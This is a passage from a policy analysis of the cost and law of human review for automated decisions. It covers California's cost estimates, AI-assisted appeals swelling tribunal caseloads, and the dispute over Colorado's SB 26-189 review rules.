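California's privacy regulator had to estimate the cost of its rules on automated decisions before adopting them. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, put it at $835 million in the first year, then $125 million to $250 million a year. They assumed that each business would need a software developer for four to six hours a day over 60 working days, at $91.14 an hour, or $21,874 to $32,810 per business. They didn't know how many businesses the rules would cover, so they averaged three guesses ranging from 13,082 to 52,326.

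The California Privacy Protection Agency then narrowed the rules to significant decisions in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* estimates that these rules cover 5,233 businesses and will cost them $447.7 million over ten years, or about $86,000 each.

Neither document gives the cost of a human review, although the rules let a business hear appeals instead of offering an opt-out. A business that heard 1,000 appeals in one year at a hypothetical $200 each would spend $200,000, more than twice the estimated average cost over ten years. The estimate therefore seems to assume that businesses will hear few appeals or that most will offer the opt-out.

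The benefits are even less certain. The California Privacy Protection Agency expects the whole package, which also covers cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, to produce $282 billion in benefits over ten years, all from preventing cybercrime. It says the rules on automated decisions have benefits it can't quantify, so whether those rules are worth their cost can't be judged from its figures.

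The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that human oversight would cost an organisation using a high-risk system roughly €5,000 to €8,000 a year, which would pay for a small part of one employee's time. The estimate covers supervising the system, and hearing appeals would cost extra.

### When AI writes the appeals

Few people ask for review, which has kept its cost down, but chatbots may be changing that. Australia's Fair Work Commission, a tribunal for workplace disputes, used to receive a little over 30,000 cases a year. It received about 44,000 in 2024–25 and expected 50,000 to 55,000 the following year. Its president called AI the only reasonable explanation, but *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?* (Tomlinson and Meers, 2026) points out that nobody has yet established how much of such increases AI has caused.

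Individual cases may also take more work. The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload increase* reports that AI-assisted submissions to the tribunal are longer, more complex and sometimes inaccurate, and take longer to resolve. British public bodies report similar problems. A group representing local government lawyers says most complaints have become ten times as long, and the longest ran to about 200 pages, according to a summary of The Guardian's reporting in 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026).

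Judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, is hard to use, but applications are rising. People in England and Wales filed 2,630 in the first half of 2026, compared with 3,647 in all of 2025. The judge in charge of the court suspects that people without lawyers are using AI to file them. Guy and Tomlinson (2026) say in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* that it would be striking if AI had a meaningful effect on judicial review, because ordinary complaints systems are much cheaper to enter.

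AI can't explain all of the pressure on tribunals. Nearly 330,000 appeals against British government decisions were open in early 2026, twice as many as before the pandemic, but the rise began in 2021–22, before ChatGPT existed. IFS, a British economic research institute, attributes the rise largely to more people requesting services. Its *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* estimates that 13 percent more capacity would have prevented the increase in the social security backlog, and 35 percent more would have prevented the increase in immigration and asylum. Individual employment claims in the UK rose 28 percent in a year, but employment judges call the evidence that AI is complicating claims anecdotal (EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026)).

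The best data come from US federal courts. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million civil cases and found that people without lawyers filed 11.3 percent of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.9 percent afterwards. The share was almost flat before the release, then rose at an increasing rate. But it fell in Social Security cases, which are the most similar to the claimant's.

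Cohen-Sasson also looked for signs of AI writing, such as sentences of similar length and words AI tends to use, in complaints about civil rights and some other federal laws. Complaints with strong signs of it cited more law but were no more likely to win, and courts dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the others. About 79 percent of the complaints with strong signs came from people new to the data, compared with 70 percent of the others, so habitual litigants don't explain the pattern. The data can't show who used AI, or what those people would have done without it.

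In the invented example with 10 percent of refusals wrong, the effect of chatbots depends on who the new appellants are. If chatbots double the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, to 40 percent, and quadruple the share of rightly refused people who appeal, to 20 percent, the net gain rises from $557,500 to $710,000. If only the rightly refused appeal more often, with the same increase to 20 percent, the net gain becomes a net loss of $50,000. The higher dismissal rate in the US suggests that chatbots may be bringing in weaker cases. Even in the better scenario, the agency must conduct 2,200 reviews instead of 650, and everyone waits longer if it doesn't hire more reviewers.

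### When AI hears the appeals

One response is to have AI read the appeals too. 凤凰网 reports that Wiltshire Council in England is considering using AI to summarise long emails and draft first replies, though people in the field expect humans to keep checking facts and making final decisions.

An AI reviewer's accuracy can matter more than its price. In the example where 1 percent of refusals are wrong, cutting the cost of a review from $200 to $10 reduces the net loss from $146,750 to $48,900. A loss remains because the AI reviewer makes more mistakes than it corrects. If it also reverses only 1 percent of correct refusals instead of 5 percent, there is a net gain of $50,100.

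A review's accuracy depends on whether it uses new information. If the same model is run again on the same file, it will probably repeat its mistake. A different model might not, but it would still be working from the $2,600 in the claimant's record. A person or a program has to read her letter and check it with the employer, because a chatbot can write a false letter as easily as a true appeal.

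*Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) describes a language-model system for deciding appeals in online commerce. In 27 test cases, the 19 that ended in a reversal took an average of 4.9 investigative steps, compared with 2.0 for the rest. The sample is small, but it suggests that an agency that skips investigation to save money will mostly harm people whose appeals should succeed.

The agency could let an AI reviewer grant appeals that new documents clearly support and send the rest to a person. Claimants with simple cases would get their money quickly, and no claimant would lose an appeal unless a person had read it. The agency would have to check a sample of the AI's approvals, because claimants who win by mistake are unlikely to report it.

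### Fees

If an agency can't review everything, it has to decide whom to turn away. The simplest method is a fee, which the agency could refund to people who win. In the example, a rightly refused person has a 5 percent chance of gaining $5,000, so a refundable fee of more than about $263 should put off anyone who knows those odds and cares only about the money. A wrongly refused person has an 80 percent chance and should be willing to pay it. But the claimant has $800 a month left after her rent, and may not have $263 to spare however good her case is.

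Britain's experience supports this worry. From 2013 the government charged people up to £1,200 to bring an employment tribunal claim, partly to discourage weak ones. Claims fell by roughly two-thirds, and the share that succeeded also fell. The UK Supreme Court ruled the fees unlawful in 2017 because they prevented people from getting justice.

Even when appeals are free, people with more money may benefit more from them. *Fairness Drift* (2026) examines property tax in Cook County, Illinois, after officials introduced an algorithm that made valuations less unfair to owners of cheaper homes. Appeals, and the reductions owners won, rose steeply with property value. This redistributed some of the gains but did not cancel the improvement in fairness.

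### Limits and permission to appeal

Some British public bodies now set word limits for complaints or make people use a template. A form with the question "Which fact is wrong, and what shows it?" would help both the claimant and the reviewer. A strict word limit would be harder on someone whose case is complicated, or who writes poorly and relies on a chatbot that writes too much.

*On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) proposes sorting appeals by their chance of success. Under this proposal, people with very little chance would get no appeal, people with a good chance would get one directly, and those in between would first have to ask the appeal body to take their case.

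A first check like this can make a review process worthwhile when it would otherwise do more harm than good. Suppose that in the 1 percent example, a clerk spends $20 worth of time on each appeal and passes on 90 percent of those from wrongly refused people but only 20 percent of the others. The agency then conducts 117 full reviews instead of 515, and the loss of $146,750 becomes a gain of $13,550. However, the clerk turns away 2 of the 20 wrongly refused people, and the gain would disappear if the weak appeals that got past the clerk were the ones most likely to fool the reviewer.

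### Triage and sampling

The agency could instead spend its reviewers' time where mistakes are likely or costly. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for software that reads financial documents. If q is the probability that the software is right, and h the probability that a mistake remains after review, review is worthwhile when

q < 1 − h − c/L

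If a review costs $200, $5,000 is at stake and there is a 5 percent chance that a mistake remains after review, the agency should review any decision that is less than 91 percent likely to be right. If $50,000 is at stake, the threshold rises to 94.6 percent. If only $200 is at stake, no review is worthwhile. A single confidence threshold for all decisions would waste money on small claims and miss mistakes in large ones. The rule also needs an accurate q, because if q is too high, the agency will miss the confident mistakes that Binns warned about.

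An agency that reviews the most valuable cases first gains less from each additional case. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves this for a model of environmental monitoring.

Random sampling is a poor way to correct individual mistakes, as the $25 loss per review showed, but it can reveal faults that affect people who never appeal. AI can make such searches cheaper by flagging files that look wrong. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for US food benefits. When staff took ten minutes to check each flag, choosing cases by risk alone typically cost 4.2 times as much as combining flags with ordinary review, in places where both methods reached the target. When a check took two and a half minutes, it cost 8 times as much. The ratio fell to 2.5 when ordinary checks succeeded 90 percent of the time rather than 50 percent,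 as in the main simulation. An agency that searched its files this way could find the claimant's old job without waiting for her to complain, provided that it looked for underpayments as carefully as overpayments.

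## What the law grants, and the dispute over Colorado's rule

The law may require a deployer to hear appeals even if hearing them would lose it money. Most such laws apply only when software made the decision with no real human involvement. Colorado passed a broader law in May 2026, and lenders, technology companies and consumer groups have been arguing since then about what its human review should involve.

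### The rights people have now

| Law | What triggers the right | Who reviews | Main exception or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly serious effects | A person acting for the deployer | If a statute authorises the decision, that statute sets the safeguards |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | Use of a high-risk AI system | Overseers the deployer appoints | The person affected can't demand a review |
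| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | A harmful decision based on a high-risk system's output | Nobody, since the right is to an explanation | Applies only where other EU law doesn't already give this right |
| Platform Work Directive (EU) | A decision that an automated system made or supported | A person at the platform | Covers only people who work through digital platforms |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision with no meaningful human involvement | A person acting for the deployer | Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement |
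| California's rules | A significant decision made by technology without human involvement | A person who can overturn it, unless the business offers an opt-out | Some hiring and admissions tools that work without unlawful discrimination |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | An adverse decision that an automated output "materially influenced" | A trained person who can override it | Only "to the extent commercially reasonable" |

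The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, prohibits fully automated decisions that seriously affect people unless a contract makes them necessary, the person has explicitly consented, or a statute authorises them. A deployer that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision. But a benefits agency usually relies on a statute, which only has to contain "suitable" safeguards. A claimant's right to a human reviewer may therefore depend on their country's benefits law.

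Britain replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. The new articles drop the general prohibition but keep strict conditions for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. People can still ask for a human and contest the result, including when a public agency made the decision.

The AI Act treats many systems used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk. Under Article 14, their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse the output and stay aware of automation bias. Article 86 lets a claimant who is refused benefits ask what part the AI played, even if a caseworker made the decision, but it doesn't entitle her to a new decision. Both articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU then moved to delay the duties for high-risk uses like these, including those in Article 14, until 2 December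 2027.

Drivers and couriers who find work through apps have the strongest rights in the table. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. Under the directive, only a human may suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can then ask for a review and must get a reply within two weeks.

California's rules and Colorado's law both apply from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares them in *A view from DC*, written for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. California's rules bind only businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, so they wouldn't help someone dealing with a benefits agency. Colorado's law applies to organizations of any size, including nonprofits, and covers insurance and public benefits.

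### The SCHUFA ruling

A lender in Germany refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA sent it a score predicting whether she would repay. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave her only a general description and argued that the lender, not the agency, had made the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges were worried that the law would otherwise have a gap, because the lender usually couldn't explain the score and the agency, which could, would have no duty to do so. The court's later ruling on the Austrian phone contract, about how much a person must be told, built on this one.

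The judgment makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a loan officer sign the refusal. It doesn't settle how much a bank must rely on a score to count as relying on it "strongly". A bank that refuses everyone who scores below 580 clearly meets that test, but a bank whose staff follow the score nine times in ten might argue that they do weigh other things.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of cases in which fully automated decisions are allowed. A company could then use the contract exception even when a human could have made the same decision. People would keep the right to human intervention, so the proposal would mostly make decisions easier to automate rather than make them final.

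### Why a deployer might add a human

A law that grants review only of fully automated decisions gives deployers a reason to add a person to the process. In the invented cost example, an agency that refused 10,000 claims spent $130,000 on appeals. Suppose it instead paid a caseworker $40 an hour to spend 30 seconds approving each refusal. That would take about 83 hours and cost about $3,300. If these approvals counted as human involvement, the agency would no longer have to hear appeals under that law and would save more than $126,000.

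Regulators and courts try to prevent this. European data protection authorities have long held that a company can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court considered the cases of drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their role was little more than symbolic.

California's regulator wrote a three-part test for reviewers. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The Cigna doctors who reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal would almost certainly fail this test.

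However, a patient who gets a refusal with a doctor's name on it can't see how long the doctor spent on the case. Journalists uncovered the Cigna figure, and the Uber drivers had to go to court. When a right depends on the deployer's internal process, the deployer effectively decides whether anyone has that right until somebody investigates.

An agency could pass even a strict test of human involvement without considering the claimant's evidence. Suppose the caseworker spends ten minutes on each refusal, which would probably count as real involvement under any of these laws. This would cost about $67,000, only about half as much as the appeals it replaces. But the caseworker reads the same record as the AI and never sees the claimant's letter, which a reviewer on appeal would have had.

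Legislators can avoid this by granting review of any decision that an automated system influenced, whether or not a human took part. The EU did so for platform workers, and Colorado for a much wider range of decisions.

### Colorado's law

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, was meant to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, but it never took effect. Its replacement, SB 26-189, became law on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law (2026).

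The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as the Senate amended it eight days before the signing, covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. When an automated output materially influences a decision against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the output's role. The person can then have factual errors in their data corrected and, as far as is commercially reasonable, get a "meaningful human review".

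Under the bill, the reviewer must have the authority to override the decision and the training to review it, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limits and the factors that produced it.

The exceptions are large, though. The Senate's version exempts most health insurers and hospitals, except in employment decisions, and treats other insurers as compliant if they follow a separate Colorado law on algorithms. A patient whose insurer used software to refuse coverage for treatment might therefore gain little. The bill covers public benefits, but it places its duties on "a person doing business in Colorado", so a state agency could argue that it doesn't have to comply.

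People also can't sue under this law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, a deployer generally gets 60 days to fix a violation before facing legal action, unless the violation is knowing or repeated. The Senate's version gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for its extra work in the first year, based on an estimate that it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

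### The August draft

The legislature left the details of human review to the attorney general, who must adopt rules by 1 January 2027. Those details are in Rule 7.7 of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, a draft filed on 11 August.

| Subject | August draft |
|---|---|
| Independence | The reviewer did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did, "whenever feasible" |
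| Authority | The reviewer can change the decision, without steering from upper management or fear of retaliation |
| Use of AI | Automated decision-making technology "may not assist" in the review |
| Deadlines | 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to complete the review and reply |
| The decision meanwhile | On hold "where possible" |
| The reply | The result, the type of review, the factors considered, and reasons specific to the evidence |
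| Basic needs | A presumption in favour of review if the harm is a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need" |

For other decisions, a deployer that says review isn't commercially reasonable must prove it with specific evidence. The draft lists seven factors, including the size of the harm, whether it is reversible, the cost of the review and the deployer's capacity. Even for basic needs, the deployer can defeat the presumption by showing that a review is technically or financially impossible or couldn't change the result.

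The draft illustrates this with a low-income tenant whose landlord uses software to predict who will pay rent. The software predicts that she won't, and the landlord doesn't renew her lease. Her record lists rental violations but omits that investigators cleared her of some of them. Running the software again wouldn't help, because it would still lack that information. The reviewer therefore has to consider the evidence she sends. The draft presumes that doing so is commercially reasonable because she could lose her home.

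In another version of the example, the tenant's record is accurate and she has always paid on time. The reviewer suspects a malfunction and audits the software. If the landlord can't correct the software, the reviewer has to make a new decision based on the tenant's evidence.

A shopper who is refused a store credit card gets much less. The reviewer checks that the software worked, sees that her credit score was below the card's threshold, and confirms the refusal without looking at the underlying evidence. This review wouldn't help a shopper who objects that the threshold is arbitrary.

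The independence rule is weak when software makes the decision alone. No employee made the decision or works under someone who did, so almost anyone on the staff would qualify as a reviewer. Protecting reviewers from pressure matters more, because a manager who wants fewer reversals can pressure a reviewer in any department.

The ban on AI assistance would stop a deployer from having a second model judge the appeal and calling the result human review. It probably wouldn't stop a reviewer from using software to summarise a long file, because the bill's definition of automated decision-making technology excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a human. It also doesn't stop the deployer from correcting the data and rerunning the original system.

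The claimant may need that last option most. Under the draft, she could ask to see the data behind her refusal, find the $900 and have it corrected. The agency would then have to repeat the decision with her real income and tell her the result. If the agency had got the figure from someone else and had no documents to support it, her word would be enough to establish that it was wrong. This would shift some of the burden of proof away from the person harmed, though the agency might argue that the employer's record counts as a document.

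Her right to a correction also doesn't depend on what is commercially reasonable. In its *Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), SIFMA, a trade association for investment banks, brokers and asset managers, agreed with the department that "commercially reasonable" limits only human review.

### The October draft and the law's enforcement

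The Colorado Attorney General's office promised a revised draft by 23 September on its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. It issued the draft on 6 October, less than three weeks before the public hearing. The revised draft moved human review to Rule 8.7.

Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed several changes but called Rule 8.7 more prescriptive than the law. Crenshaw reads the law as requiring only a trained reviewer with the authority to override. That summary omits the duties to consider the primary evidence and not to default to the system's output, which are most likely to prevent rubber-stamping.

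Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported for Auton AI News that enforcement was suspended after xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April over Colorado's 2024 AI law. The suspension most likely concerns that law, which SB 26-189 repealed and replaced. The attorney general's office says the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and deployers have no duties under it until then, so there is nothing to suspend yet. Zweifel-Keegan still described that date as a compliance deadline on 20 November. The Chamber also asked for a grace period in late October, which its members would have little need for if a court had already blocked enforcement. The new law could still be challenged in the future.

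Enforcement may also be light at first because, according to Crenshaw, the attorney general's department said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while deployers adapt. The Chamber objects that this statement isn't binding and doesn't explain what counts as egregious. A rejected tenant has a similar complaint, since she can't tell whether the state would pursue an ordinary violation of her rights.

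### When AI counts as an influence

A deployer owes no review if the AI's output was too minor to influence the decision. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions of "too minor." The first depends on whether the output's own effect was trivial, whatever the human did. The second depends on how the output compares with the rest of the information, and on whether a qualified person assessed that information independently and could have rejected the output. SIFMA preferred the second, and the October draft adopted it.

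AFSA (2026), the consumer lenders' trade association, said even this definition assumed too much human analysis. It pointed out that in high-volume lending a fixed rule often decides the outcome, such as a minimum credit score or a bar on applicants who recently went bankrupt. The October draft now lets deployers cite consistently applied cut-offs as evidence that an AI's output wasn't a material influence.

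That change could exempt the lender with the 580 cut-off, depending on how the state treats cut-offs based on a score. Landau and colleagues used the same lender to argue that review rights should cover such decisions. In the EU, the score itself might count as the decision because the lender relies on it so heavily.

The Chamber wants to go further and exclude any tool that applies preset human criteria, since such tools exercise no discretion. But such a tool can still make errors that affect thousands of people. Robodebt applied a preset formula to every case, and this exclusion would exempt a private system that worked the same way. The benefits claimant was also refused under a simple income limit, applied to a false figure.

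The Chamber has a better argument about the draft's presumption. As Crenshaw describes it, the state will presume that an output influenced a decision if the output was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because these conditions can't distinguish a careful reviewer who independently reaches the same answer from one who simply approves the output. Crenshaw adds that businesses will have less reason to pay for human judgement if it doesn't exempt them from the law.

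Agreement with an AI is poor evidence of how carefully someone worked. But the presumption only determines who has the burden of proof, and the deployer has the records. The deployer could have caseworkers decide a random sample of claims before seeing the AI's answer, then compare their refusal rate with the rate on similar claims where they saw the answer first. A large difference would show that the AI was influencing decisions. A deployer could settle this factual part of the dispute for its own system, but who should lose when nobody has checked is a question of principle.

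CCIA (2026), which represents computer and internet companies, wants Colorado to raise its threshold towards California's, which covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A common threshold would save money for companies that operate in both states. It would also give companies in Colorado the same incentive as in California to add a qualified human before the decision, since doing so could remove the right to a review afterwards.

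### Who may review a decision

SIFMA wants reviewers chosen for their competence and authority, and asks the state to confirm that they needn't belong to a separate part of the organisation. It also wants existing complaint and dispute procedures to satisfy the review requirement. Under the August draft, reviewers don't have to come from a separate department, and they must be separate from the original decision-maker only where feasible, so SIFMA and the state may be closer to agreement than they appear in SIFMA's letter.

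They differ mainly over whether people do in fact correct close colleagues' decisions as readily as strangers'. Medicare Advantage insurers reverse most of the denials that patients appeal to them, so internal review can change results. Those reversals don't show whether an outsider would have reversed more denials or made better decisions. An employer or lender could test this by randomly assigning appeals to reviewers inside and outside the original team and including some files with known mistakes. If the inside reviewers caught as many of those mistakes as the outside reviewers, SIFMA's position would be hard to fault.

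NetChoice, another technology trade group, argues that a reviewer should assess the decision and its evidence, not audit the system's technical output. This seems right for the tenant with the perfect payment record. A small landlord who bought the software can't easily audit it, but can read two years of rent receipts in a few minutes. An audit might do more for other tenants, which is a good reason for the state or the software's developer to carry one out.

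NetChoice also warns that requiring too much human involvement could bring back the inconsistency that automated tools reduce. The research on noise supports this warning when a reviewer only rereads the file, but treating a cleared tenant the same as a guilty one isn't useful consistency.

### Refusals in large numbers

SIFMA wants deployers to be able to deny human review of high-volume decisions where reassessment is commercially unreasonable, as long as the notice clearly states the criteria that led to the refusal. Its examples are "employment application denials" and "credit card denials".

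The cost argument is much stronger for store cards than for jobs. In the invented cost model, review was never worth its cost when a mistake did only $250 of harm, which may be about right for a shopper who can use another card. Losing a job could easily cost someone more than $5,000, and at that level review was worthwhile even when only a few percent of refusals were wrong. A large number of refusals doesn't by itself make each review less worthwhile, and an employer that rejects 10,000 applicants has to review only those who ask.

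Employers have a difficulty that lenders don't, because somebody else may have the job by the time a rejected applicant proves that the software misread her qualifications. A quick review before the employer makes an offer would help her more than a thorough one afterwards, but the draft's 45 days could be longer than many hiring rounds.

Clear criteria would help some applicants. An applicant who learns that the employer requires five years' experience, and that its system recorded three, can ask for a correction. But the right to correct facts doesn't cover the complaint of an applicant who has six years of relevant experience in an unusual job, which the system recorded correctly but didn't count. She needs someone to consider whether it should count.

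SIFMA also wants to limit "basic human need" to food, shelter, clothing and medical care, and to make clear that it never includes lending. The draft doesn't define the phrase, so a definition would help both sides. But a family that needs a loan to keep its home might reasonably see the loan as a matter of shelter. A bank could reply that its duty is to lend to people who will repay, and that housing people is the government's job. This disagreement is about what private lenders owe the people they refuse, so better figures on the cost of review won't resolve it.

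### Scores, stays and the timetable

The August draft would require deployers to tell people the scores behind a refusal, such as a predicted property-damage risk of 82 out of 100. SIFMA and the Chamber object that disclosing scores could expose trade secrets or help fraudsters avoid detection. However, reconstructing a realistic model would take a great many scores. The law already lets deployers withhold trade secrets, and the Senate's version excludes fraud-prevention activities from the decisions it covers. The remaining risk is mostly to the commercial value of ordinary scoring models, and it is real but smaller than the objection about fraud implies.

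SIFMA objects on legal grounds to requiring deployers to suspend decisions during a review. It says the law gives people a right to ask for a review but doesn't impose that requirement. SIFMA argues that if the attorney general wants such a requirement, the department should identify its basis in the statute or ask the legislature to add one. The text of the Senate's version supports SIFMA's reading, since its section on review doesn't mention suspending decisions.

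A stay would still help some people a great deal. A tenant whose lease is about to end could remain at home while the reviewer reads her evidence, much as the welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly* were entitled to keep their benefits until a hearing. A stay would not help the rent claimant, because she has never received the money and suspending the refusal of her claim would not give it to her.

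Businesses also say they need more time. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that industry groups at the October hearing raised concerns about the short timetable and possible conflicts with existing laws. SIFMA asked the state not to enforce the rules until January 2028, noting that banks would have to hire and train reviewers, rewrite notices and get documents from their software suppliers. SIFMA accepted the 45-day limit for each review, which suggests its members worry more about setting up the review process than about running it.

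The Chamber wants at least twelve months after the final rules appear, or a staged start. It also asked the department to publish an estimate of what the rules will cost. California published a rough estimate, and without one nobody can say whether Colorado's timetable is realistic. The estimate would be most useful if it also covered what people would lose by going without a review during the extra year.

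### What the consumer groups want

Consumer, privacy and children's advocacy groups filed joint comments before the first draft (EPIC, CFA and Fairplay, 2026). EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, reports that the groups asked for clear notices, risk assessments before anyone deploys a system, and narrow limits on when a deployer can escape a penalty by fixing a violation.

Risk assessments would address mistakes that nobody appeals, which human review on request can't do. Like Green's proposal that agencies justify a system before they use it, they would put the burden on the deployer rather than the tenant. The 2024 law required impact assessments, but the Senate's version of its replacement doesn't. If the attorney general restored them by rule, business groups could claim that the department had exceeded its authority, and their claim would be even stronger than the one SIFMA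 makes about stays.

After the October hearing, EPIC called the draft a positive step, but its counsel Kara Williams testified that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm. Industry groups say the rules are too strict. Both can be right, because the draft has detailed rules for conducting a review but leaves deployers several ways to argue that they don't owe one.

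The groups are concerned about the chance to fix violations partly on principle, because it treats a deployer's first ignored request as a mistake to correct and not a wrong to punish. They are also concerned about delay. Suppose the landlord ignores the tenant's request for the full 45 days. The tenant complains, and the attorney general gives the landlord another 60 days to fix the violation. Even if the state acts the day she complains, she could wait 105 days for a review, and her lease may have ended long before then.
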